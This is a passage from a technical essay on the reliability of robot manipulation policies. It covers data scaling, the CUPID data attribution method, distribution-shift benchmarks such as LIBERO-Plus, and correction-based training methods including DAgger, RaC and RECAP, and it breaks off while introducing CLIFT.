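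Some studies do measure success. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports consistent gains on real robots as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video of people at work, then gave each model the same 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* (2026), topicqueue describes a similar experiment, with up to a million hours of video, on Dyna-2, a model from Dyna Robotics. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested three tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials of each.

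The last column below gives the exponent that would connect the first and last results if failures followed a power law.

| Test | Growth in data | Success or score | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, familiar scenes | 500 times | 87 to 89% throughout | About 0 |
| Simulated tasks, new backgrounds | 500 times | 49% to 73% | 0.10 |
| Simulated tasks, everything randomised | 500 times | 21.5% to 43% | 0.05 |
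| Dyna-2, 14 tasks | 1,000 times | 20% to 53% | 0.08 |
| Three real tasks, best method | 5 times | 63% to 85% | 0.56 |

With an exponent of 0.1, each additional nine of reliability would require ten billion times as much data, so nobody will reach 99.9 percent that way. The real-robot exponent of 0.56 is much more encouraging, since each nine would require about 60 times as much data, but it comes from 60 trials per data point. When the same researchers trained on hand motions instead, success rose to 75 percent at 3,000 hours and then fell to 55 percent at 5,000, which suggests that these results are noisy.

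Averages can also hide sudden gains. Dyna-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million hours. Exponents measured at low success rates may therefore be a poor guide to later performance.

The flat row in the table is the most relevant to a factory. Human video made Ma and colleagues' policies much better in scenes that had changed, but hardly affected how often they failed in scenes like those in their robot demonstrations. With an earlier version of their model, success in familiar scenes rose by about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video, reaching 80 percent. That rate of increase can't continue indefinitely, because success would eventually pass 100 percent.

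None of these curves extends above 99 percent success. The strongest results near that level come from Generalist, whose GEN-1 model succeeded 99 percent of the time on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), against an average of 64 percent for GEN-0. The failure rate fell 36-fold while the training data less than doubled, from 270,000 hours to just over half a million. More data can't plausibly explain most of that drop. GEN-1 was also trained with new methods, including reinforcement learning, and runs differently on the robot. Generalist also reports that a robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without intervention. This suggests the success rate may be above 99 percent for one simple task, but doesn't show how the rate would improve with more data.

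Large-scale pretraining may also help less directly, by reducing the number of examples a policy needs of each rare case. In scenes with new backgrounds, a model that Ma and colleagues had pretrained on 5,000 hours of video did better with 5 robot demonstrations per task than a model with no pretraining did with 50. Generalist found that GEN-1.5 succeeded 83 percent of the time on ten new tasks after five minutes of data on each. If a situation occurs once every five days, needing 5 examples instead of 50 shortens the time to collect them from eight months to less than one.

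### Collecting what the robot fails on

Variety makes each hour of data more useful. Ma and colleagues compared two 100-hour selections from the same collection, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288. Their fitted curves imply that the wider selection raised success in scenes with new backgrounds by roughly eight percentage points.

Recording the situations in which the policy fails is even more efficient. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes takes 500,000 episodes of ordinary operation to appear 50 times, but a person who knows about it can set it up 50 times in an afternoon.

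Amin and colleagues tested this with a shirt-folding policy. They laid each shirt flat in a position from which the policy often failed to fold it with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time from that position. An imperfect fix can be enough when the situation is rare. If the position came up once in 10,000 episodes, the remaining 3 percent failure rate would cause one failure in more than 300,000 episodes.

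At 1,200 attempts each, the 190 rare repairs in the model above would take 228,000 attempts. At 43 seconds per attempt, one robot could do that in under four months, and a fleet could do it in days, so robot time isn't necessarily the obstacle. Someone first has to discover each situation, work out what caused the failure and find a way to reproduce it. A repair can also break something that used to work.

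### Tracing failures to demonstrations with CUPID

Some failures come from demonstrations already in the training set, which can be hard to spot by eye. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to calculate which demonstrations made a policy succeed or fail. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model.

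The team first trains a policy by behaviour cloning and runs it $m$ times, scoring each rollout $\tau_i$ as $R_i = 1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. Then, for an action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$, and a recorded action $a$ in state $s$ from a demonstration, CUPID calculates

$$\psi = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the training loss on the recorded action, and $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, converts it into the change in the policy's weights $\theta$ that extra emphasis on that action would cause. The first factor measures how that change would affect the probability of what the robot did. A positive $\psi$ means that the recorded action made the robot's action more likely. (The full matrix is too large to compute for a modern network, so CUPID uses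 an approximation.)

The score of a demonstration $\xi$ adds up these influences over rollouts of $T$ steps:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi.$$

A demonstration scores high if training on it made the policy more likely to take the actions in successful rollouts, and low if it made the actions in failed ones more likely. The team can then delete the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or choose the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and retrain.

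Agia and colleagues tried this on a real arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, and used 25 rollouts to calculate the scores. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable in a way the camera couldn't see. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time.

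In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf in a direction that depended on whether another book lay on top. The background colour happened to correlate with the direction in the demonstrations, and the policy had partly learned to follow the colour. Removing the demonstrations that CUPID identified as contributing to failures raised the policy's success rate from 44 to 84 percent. On a knot-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID improved the success rate by 38 percent.

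Methods that rate demonstrations by how clean they look did worse on the bin and the book. They favoured the smooth, consistent sliding motion, the one that failed. The curated data for the knot and the bin also improved π0, so large-scale pretraining hadn't taught that model to ignore bad examples.

These are large gains, but each result rests on 25 test rollouts, so a measured rate of 84 percent could reflect a true rate from about 64 to 95 percent. Deleting data doesn't always help. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on another task, 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough. CUPID ranks the demonstrations but doesn't determine how many to remove.

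The method gets harder to use as a policy improves. At 99.9 percent reliability, 25 rollouts have a 2.5 percent chance of including a failure. Collecting 25 failures would take about 25,000 episodes, or nearly two weeks at the station, and in a long tail most of those failures might have different causes. Deleting demonstrations also can't add missing situations to the training data.

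## Why does a policy that passed its tests fail in a changed workplace?

Besides producing rare situations, most workplaces change over time. A supplier redesigns a box, someone knocks a camera, or a gripper pad wears smooth. These distribution shifts come from outside the policy, unlike compounding error, which starts with the policy's own mistakes. *Physical AI* points out that the two need different remedies. If a camera has moved, for example, someone can move it back.

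A change in the workplace usually lasts until someone notices it, so the failures it causes come in a burst. At 2,000 cycles a day, a 99.9 percent success target allows 180 failures in 90 days. If a knocked camera cuts the success rate to 60 percent, the station reaches 180 failures in less than six hours.

### Where the changes come from

New objects and packaging can cause failures at several steps. A new label may stop the policy from recognising an object, and a new shape may make a familiar grasp slip. Moderate changes of shape have a limited effect. When *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tapered, twisted or otherwise deformed the target objects in simulation, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 87 percent of the time, down from 97.5 percent.

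A change in weight is harder to handle because it may not show in the image. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made simulated containers heavier, as if someone had filled them, and signalled the change in the instruction or the picture. Most of the six VLAs tested lifted the heavy objects the same way as the light ones, and success fell. Three moved differently, but they were reacting to the new wording or picture, not to the weight. The test was harsh, since one mug went from 16.5 to 186 grams.

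Changes in lighting and background affect how the network recognises what is in the image, even when no object has moved. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested π0.5 on two real tasks, handing over a flower and moving a cucumber. The policy succeeded in 18 of 20 normal trials, 12 of 20 under dimmed white light with a pulsing coloured lamp, 9 of 20 with a checkered tablecloth, and 7 of 20 with a similar object next to the target.

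If a camera moves, the policy may still recognise the objects but reach for the wrong place. It has learned which arm motion goes with which position in the image, and moving the camera changes that relation. Turning a camera by two degrees shifts the apparent position of an object one metre away by 3.5 centimetres, which is enough to miss a small part. In simulation, *RoboLab* found that policies tolerated a displaced external camera much better than a displaced wrist camera.

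The same command from a policy can produce different motions in two robot arms of the same model, because their calibration, joint friction and gripper wear can differ. The effect of a weakened joint depends on which joint it is. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), a policy tested in simulation kept its 97.5 percent success rate however much the researchers weakened the fourth joint, but its success rate collapsed when they weakened either of two joints nearer the base.

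People can block a camera's view or move something while the robot is working, which makes the policy's latest image wrong or incomplete. I found no controlled test with people in the scene, but two experiments tested similar disruptions. *LIBERO-VPro* hid the target from a real robot's fixed camera while the wrist camera could still see it. π0.5's successes fell from 10 in 10 trials to 3 on one task and to none on another. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changed the camera view partway through simulated tasks. Of 480 cases that π0.5 completed with either view kept throughout, it failed 48 when the view changed midway.

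Slow drift changes how the robot moves or senses over hours or weeks. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) worked a small arm under load to heat its motors. The arm's policy lifted an object in all 20 trials when the arm was cool, in 15 when the shoulder was above 50°C, and in 14 when the wrist was hot too. A short test with cool motors would have missed the problem. The paper also reports that the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, saw success on two-armed tasks drop sharply within weeks and blamed wear in a few joints.

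Some drift reverses by itself. *KineSoft* (2025) measured sensor drift of up to 8.3 percent over 1,000 cycles in a soft robot hand, and the drift disappeared after a rest. Mechanical wear doesn't reverse by itself, and better control can't always make up for it. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the remaining failures on one task after training came mainly from hardware, including casters that stuck after long use.

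### Perturbing a benchmark that policies had nearly solved

Most controlled tests of outside change use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, some of which Lazzati and colleagues used to compare action chunks. Developers usually train on up to 50 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, then test on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the tests repeat the training instructions, objects and backgrounds, and that the starting positions differ too little for a person to see. When they moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 percent to zero. π0.5 still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks.

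In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of the test setup at a time. The policy π0 succeeded 94 percent of the time on the original tasks and about 79 percent with new lighting or a new background. Its success rate fell to 16 percent when the camera was moved and to 7 percent when the arm started in a different pose. Under changed lighting, another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 86 percent of the time with a wrist camera and 68 percent without one. Not every model follows the same pattern, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes one that does worst when lighting and table textures change.

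The finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 variants of the tasks. In November 2026, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested nine public VLAs on 420 of them. These are some of the results:

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
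| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| Lookup of similar demonstrations | 91.7% | 82.4% |

π0.5 and VLA-JEPA are almost equal on the ordinary tests, but under perturbation the failure rate of π0.5 rises about sixfold and that of VLA-JEPA about ninefold. The best scores are well above the 70 percent that led the original LIBERO-Plus tests, though some of the progress may come from tuning to the benchmark. According to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), the developers of VLANeXt, which scores 84 percent, chose its design by what did best on LIBERO-Plus.

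The result also depends heavily on which changes a benchmark includes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 perturbations at three strengths, including errors in the robot's measured position and delays in its actions. π0.5 averaged 63 percent success under these changes. Across seven VLAs, errors in the measured position of the gripper cut success to 39 percent of its normal level, while an extra object on the table left it at 78 percent. Success could also drop suddenly as a perturbation got stronger. π0.5 kept two thirds of its normal success under mild motion blur but almost none under strong blur.

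### What the collapse shows

The last row of the table comes from a program with no trained policy. It stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, finds the ones most similar to the present moment, and blends the motions that followed them. It scores 92 percent on LIBERO, so a high score on that benchmark shows little more than recall. Grachev and colleagues found that the trained VLAs also stay close to their demonstrations, with motions nearer to some training example than a human demonstrator's held-out motions were.

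Several experiments suggest that the policies recall mainly the layout of a scene. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, the policy still reached for the object's usual place and closed the gripper. In *LIBERO-VPro*, masking the target in the camera images hardly affected π0.5, which still succeeded 93 percent of the time. But when the target was moved and another object took its usual place, success fell to 22 percent. On a real robot, the same change reduced π0.5's successes from 10 in 10 trials to 1 on one task and 0 on another.

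Policies can learn to ignore their instructions in much the same way. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate barely changed. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. Training does little to make a policy use the instruction if the scene already identifies the task. Grachev and colleagues' lookup program still succeeded about 65 percent of the time when it ignored the instruction.

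Recall can't fully explain the collapse, however, because the lookup program lost only 9 points on LIBERO-Plus, less than any of the VLAs. Many of the benchmark's variants evidently require no new behaviour. The policy only has to recognise that the scene is still familiar, and some VLAs must fail to do that. A score of 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus therefore doesn't prove that a policy understands its task.

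### Do simulated changes match real ones?

One objection to these benchmarks is that real equipment compensates for some changes before they reach the policy. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations and ran each ten times in normal light and ten times in a room about a twelfth as bright. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. The front camera's image was 3 percent darker in the dim room and the wrist camera's was 19 percent darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. A simulator that darkened the images in proportion to the light would have tested the policies on much darker images than this robot's cameras produced.

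The objection is a good one for simple changes in brightness, but automatic exposure can't remove a hard shadow or a patterned tablecloth. Cowling's result also doesn't show that the policies can handle dark images, since they received hardly any, and 40 trials are too few to rule out a drop of 10 points.

The simulated changes can also be larger than anything likely in a factory. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far away and swings it around the scene by 15 degrees or more, while a knocked factory camera might turn by two degrees. The benchmark doesn't weight changes by how often they happen, so its average can't predict a station's failure rate. The policies in these tests learned each task from a few dozen demonstrations with the camera in one place, so a company that trains on more varied data should do better.

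But simulation can understate risks too. In *LIBERO-VPro*, adding an object of the same category as the target lowered π0.5's score by nine points in simulation, while in *Ego Guidance* a similar object beside the target lowered it by 55 points on real robots. The tasks differ and the real test had only 20 trials per condition, but I wouldn't assume the simulated drop is an upper limit on the real one. LIBERO-Plus also leaves out worn joints and hot motors. These benchmarks are most useful for choosing which changes to try on the real robot.

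### Testing where the training data came from

Teams often test a policy on the same robot and table they used to record its demonstrations, because the equipment is already there. A near-perfect result is then evidence that the policy works reliably at that station, as long as the station stays the same. This may be all a factory needs if the team recorded the demonstrations where the robot will work, but the result gives very little evidence about how the policy would perform at a second station.

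Even conditions meant to stay the same are hard to reproduce. Cowling matched the brightness of the normal-light trials to that of the demonstrations, yet the front-camera images from those trials differed more in colour from the training images than the dark-room images did. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that measured success can range from 0 to 100 percent with the same props, task and model, partly because of who sets up the scene. One tester adapted to the policy and came to favour box positions where it did well.

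*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a better test. It trained policies for five tasks on data from up to 96 robots, then evaluated them on two robots that had contributed no data. Success rates were 93.3 to 99.2 percent over 120 trials per task, which is good evidence that the policies don't depend on the quirks of one arm. But the test included only two new robots. By the formula for clean trials, good results on both can't rule out trouble on as many as 78 percent of other robots.

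### Training for change

The most direct remedy is to include the expected changes in the training data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated trajectories with varied scenes. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68 to 80 percent. The score rose from 56 to 93 percent when the camera was moved, but only from 22 to 30 percent when the starting pose was different. The training and the test used the same kinds of change, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a change that nobody anticipated.

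Results on real robots are similarly mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained policies to choose consistent actions from different camera views, then tested them with a camera position they hadn't seen. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid. On a task that required carefully aligning headphones with a stand, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 after ordinary training on several views.

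Variation in training has to match the cause of the failure. *Physical AI* gives the examples of varying friction if objects slip and varying camera placement if the view is wrong. Sagar and Senanayake compared remedies for weakened motors in simulation and found that standard randomised training gave no improvement on average.

Pretraining on many kinds of robot may also help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. π0.5, which had such training, leads the table above, but π0 had it too and scored only 43 percent on LIBERO-Plus in tests by Grachev and colleagues. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that several models reach top scores on ordinary LIBERO with no robot pretraining, so that benchmark can't show whether pretraining on many robots helps. A proper test would train one model with and without data from other robots, then compare the two versions under perturbed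 conditions.

### Adapting and maintaining the robot

When a product changes permanently, a few new demonstrations are often the most practical fix. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested a policy before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions' success rates fell to nearly zero when a different kind of object replaced the book they had learned to handle, and the researchers concluded that the policy needed demonstrations of the new object or practice with it. Generalist's results with five minutes of data per task suggest that a robot can resume work quickly, though with reliability still well below 99.9 percent.

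If the hardware has changed, restoring it usually makes more sense than retraining the policy. A technician can return a camera to its marked position, replace worn pads and recalibrate the joints. A policy trained to compensate for a worn pad could perform worse when someone fits a new one. *Physical AI* recommends logging the hardware configuration and the measured response to each command along with the outcome, to help tell these cases apart. Running a frozen reference policy now and then would also reveal drift.

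Cowling suggests comparing the brightness and colour of current images with those of the training images, and logging camera settings, which can reset without warning when someone reconnects a camera. A team shouldn't change a setting between training and use, even to correct an apparent mistake, because the correction is also a distribution shift.

Software can compensate for some hardware changes. Sagar and Senanayake's program reads the temperature, current and voltage of each motor and adjusts the policy's commands. On the hot arm, it raised the number of successful trials out of 20 from 15 in one condition and 14 in the other to 17 in both, a gain too small to be sure of. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), the success rate of a self-compensating version of π0.5 still dropped from 84 to 57 percent as a simulated payload got heavier.

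### One narrow policy or a broad one?

A company can train a policy for one task at one station, or use a broad policy that works across many tasks and places but is less reliable. The highest success rates mostly come from specialised policies, such as those in *Learning from Fleet Experience* and the Generalist model that reached 99 percent on three tasks. Lu, Gao and Jia (2025) argue in *ImaginationPolicy* that VLAs can be less reliable than well-engineered conventional systems, especially with new objects or robots, but they state this as motivation and don't measure it.

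These comparisons don't show that breadth itself reduces reliability, because the specialised policies also had more practice on their tasks. Fei and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, between versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on one group of LIBERO tasks at a time and a version trained on all four groups together. At this small scale, breadth made little difference to reliability. The broader version scored 97.6 percent on the ordinary tests, against 97.1 for the narrower versions, and 67.9 percent under perturbation, against 69.6.

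A team can also combine the two approaches by specialising a broad model, and the fleet policies all started from π0. But specialising can damage what the broad model had learned. When Grachev and colleagues used π0's internal image representation to look up demonstrations, the lookup succeeded 87 percent of the time before π0 was specialised for LIBERO and 18 percent afterwards. This damage isn't inevitable, since specialising improved the lookup under perturbation for most of the other models.

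Whether a narrow or a broad policy fails less often depends on how often conditions differ from those in training. Suppose the narrow policy fails in 0.1 percent of normal cycles and 40 percent of changed ones, while the broad policy fails in 2 percent of normal cycles and 10 percent of changed ones. The narrow policy fails less often overall if fewer than 6 percent of cycles are changed, which is about three weeks a year. A factory with fixtures and regular maintenance can probably stay below that, but a robot that works in a different home every day can't.

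## How can human corrections and failed attempts be used for training?

Each failure at work shows a situation the robot's policy can't handle yet. A person can show the robot what it should have done, or a training program can use the result to identify which of the robot's own actions helped. Several recent systems do both.

### DAgger: labelling the states a policy reaches

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the classic way to collect corrections. The procedure of Ross and colleagues has four steps:

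1. An expert performs the task, and the team trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task while a program records every state it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The team adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and goes back to step 2.

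After a fixed number of rounds, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps, because a weak first policy would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better policy will never visit.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a steering mistake can send the kart over the edge. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and didn't fall at all after 15.

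Their second game, Super Mario Bros., shows more clearly that the expert's own data lacks examples of recovery. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a policy trained only on its play often got stuck right up against one. DAgger's later rounds included many such moments, each labelled with how to get past the obstacle. A robot that presses a plug against the rim of its socket is stuck in much the same way.

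Labelling is the hard part on a real robot. Ten seconds of driving the kart needed 50 steering values, whereas ten seconds of arm motion at 50 commands a second needs 500 labels, each covering several joints. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) also points out that an expert who labels actions without being fully in control sees the machine respond late or not at all, which probably makes the labels worse. Labelling this way can also be unsafe.

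### Taking over, and backing up first

In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' variant of DAgger, a person watches the policy and takes over only when needed. The person has full control during the correction, and the training data then includes a recording of them recovering from a situation the policy got into. This worked better than DAgger or behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed what the operator does after taking over. Suppose a robot is hanging up a shirt and the hanger has caught on the outside of the collar. Most operators would work the hanger in from there. In RaC, the operator first moves the hanger back above the shirt, where the policy has often been before, and then inserts it. The operator's screen helps by showing where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations.

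Backing up is easier to learn than finishing the task from an awkward position, because far more positions count as "above the shirt" than as "inside the collar". A policy that has learned to back up can also try again, which raises its chance of success, as any retry does.

The episode ends as soon as the operator completes the correction. If it continued, later stages would start from states the person had partly set up, which the policy might never reach alone. In a simulated assembly task, stopping early led to better policies for the same amount of human data.

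Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.7 percent of episodes in a one percent sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset. Even operators who took over from a failing policy recorded three to ten frames of pushing forward for every frame of backing up, unless the researchers told them to do both, in which case the ratio was between 1:1 and 2:1.

On the shirt task, RaC succeeded in 78.3 percent of 60 trials with 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours, but on a different robot. With only 60 trials, RaC's true success rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 87 percent, so the comparison suggests that RaC needs much less data, but not that it is more reliable. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording more full demonstrations. RaC's data budget excludes episodes the policy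 finished alone, although someone had to watch those too.

### Where corrections run out

The supervisor's time is the most obvious limit on collecting corrections. At the station that runs 2,000 cycles a day, 500 corrections take five days to collect if the policy succeeds 95 percent of the time, and 250 days if it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues likewise saw the number of correction frames per round fall as their policies improved. When failures are so rare, few people could stay alert enough to take over in time.

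A company with paying customers can collect corrections more cheaply, because someone has to step in when its robots fail anyway. The remote teams at Ultra and Weave already record people dealing with the failures that matter to customers. But a remote operator's main job is to complete the order, and the quickest way is usually to continue from where the robot got stuck. Unless the company asks operators to do otherwise, their recordings will probably contain few of the recoveries that made RaC effective.

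Corrections can also come too late. Amin and colleagues note that a correction's value depends on whether the person recognises the right moment to step in and then does the task well. If the operator takes over after the robot has dropped a cup, the recording shows how to pick up a cup but not how to hold one. This problem is likely to get worse at high reliability, since the remaining mistakes, such as a slightly loose grip, may be hard to see before they cause a failure.

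In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators corrected the policy by taking over from it across a fleet of robots on five tasks, including assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. Average success rose from 36.3 percent with demonstrations alone to 81.0 percent with corrections. Adding robots helped at first, but the gains then levelled off on two tasks, and performance fell on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that there may not have been enough people to monitor the larger fleets.

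In the same study, six people performed each task by remote control, 20 times each. They succeeded about 80.6 percent of the time on average, nearly the same rate as the corrected policies. The match is partly luck, since the policies did better than the people at packing phones and worse at charging them. Still, it fits with the idea that demonstrators' own performance limits what a policy can learn by imitating them.

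### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

Training on corrections normally leaves out most of what the robot did. HG-DAgger and RaC exclude the policy's own actions before a takeover, because copying them would teach the mistake. But those actions contain useful information about what causes failure. RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6, keeps them and labels each one as better or worse than expected. Physical Intelligence released the method in November 2025, and the paper appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

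RECAP starts with a reward for every time step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the episode succeeded,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A person only has to judge whether the whole episode succeeded. For a successful episode, the total reward from any moment onwards is minus the number of steps left. For a failed one, it is much lower, because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large.

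Next, the team trains a value function, a separate network that predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of the total, and the probability-weighted average of the ranges is the value $V$. When success is nearly certain, $-V$ is roughly the number of steps left, and $V$ drops sharply if the robot is heading for failure.

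The value function makes it possible to score a short stretch of actions by comparing the situation before and after it. The score, called the advantage, is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the robot has 600 steps left according to the value function, and 50 steps later it has 520 left. The advantage is $-50-520+600=30$, so the robot has saved 30 steps compared with what the value function expected. If it had instead picked something up badly and the prediction had become 900 steps, the advantage would be −350.

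A value function helps with mistakes whose consequences appear later. Amin and colleagues give the example of a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grasps it at a bad angle, the problem appears only when the robot tries to fit it into the machine. A value function that has learned how such grasps tend to end will drop at the grasp, which identifies the grasp as the mistake. It can also reveal mistakes inside successful episodes. In one laundry recording, the robot's arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded, and the value fell at that moment even though the robot later finished the task.

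The program then compares each advantage with a threshold that the team sets for the task. It labels the training example "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above the threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy receives this label as text along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the recorded action as before. When the policy runs on the robot, its input always includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

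### Why bad data becomes usable

Ordinary behaviour cloning learns to imitate the whole mixture of good and bad actions in its data. With the label, the same network learns the two kinds of action separately. Bayes' rule shows the effect of asking for the good kind:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid o, a)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}.$$

Here $\pi(a\mid o)$ is how often the data contains action $a$ in situation $o$. Suppose the robot grips a box flap firmly in 20 percent of its attempts and loosely in 80 percent, and that firm grips earn the positive label 90 percent of the time and loose ones 30 percent. Then 42 percent of all grips are positive, and $0.18/0.42$, or 43 percent, of those are firm. Asking for positive actions therefore more than doubles the share of firm grips. If the label rates stayed the same, another round of practice and training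 would raise it to 69 percent.

The value function must be trained on failed attempts to detect early signs of failure, and the policy must be trained on them to distinguish bad actions from good ones. Some methods instead give bad actions little or no weight. Amin and colleagues tried one such method, advantage-weighted regression, on the same laundry data. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower than with RECAP. A policy-gradient method also did much worse.

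If the robot has never tried a firm grip, $\pi(a\mid o)$ in the formula is zero and relabelling can't raise it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP has no special way of exploring and depends on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. RECAP gives every human correction the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This lets a person introduce an action the robot would never have found, but it also means that a clumsy correction counts as a good example.

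One round of RECAP consists of collecting attempts, retraining the value function, relabelling the data and retraining the policy. Both networks restart from their general pretrained versions each round, which avoids drift over several rounds. Retraining took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor. The robot doesn't need the value function while it works, so the method doesn't slow it down.

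### What RECAP achieved

On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice with RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures compared with the same model after training on demonstrations for the task. Success rates ended above 90 percent on every task except folding varied laundry.

The box task shows how much practice this takes. The robot had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, stick on a label and put the box in a crate. The team ran two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes, all 1,920 would take 320 hours of robot time. Afterwards, the robot succeeded about 90 percent of the time at folding and at labelling. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so a team that stopped after one round might have concluded that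 the method didn't work.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without any corrections. After 300 attempts it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, and the next 300 mostly made it faster. The 97 percent success rate on the misplaced collar also came from RECAP.

The 13-hour espresso run is good evidence that the robot can keep working for most of a day, but it is less informative about the robot's success rate. At the full 200 seconds allowed per drink, 13 hours is enough time for 234 drinks. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would fail on about 23 of them and could still run for the full 13 hours.

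These are real improvements, but success rates on most tasks remain in the nineties. Getting from 90 to 99.9 percent would take nearly seven halvings of the failure rate, and each would leave fewer failures to learn from. Many of the remaining failures on the box task were time-outs, so a faster robot might close part of the gap.

The reward may also become less helpful at high reliability. Suppose $C_{\text{fail}}$ equals 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds. A grasp that causes one extra failure in 1,000 attempts adds an average penalty of 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. If the risky grasp saves more time than that, it scores higher than a safer one. Even if it saves no time, the value function would have to detect a difference of 10 steps in a prediction that may run to thousands. A larger penalty would favour the safer grasp, but the network would still need enough examples to learn that the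 risk exists.

### CLIFT: practice through a fine-tuning service

RECAP's label is only text, so a team can use the same idea without seeing the model's inner workings. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini Robotics On-Device, which outside users can adapt only through a fine-tuning service. Users upload examples of images, instructions and actions, and get back a trained policy. They can't change the training objective or read the network's weights, which rules out most forms of reinforcement learning.

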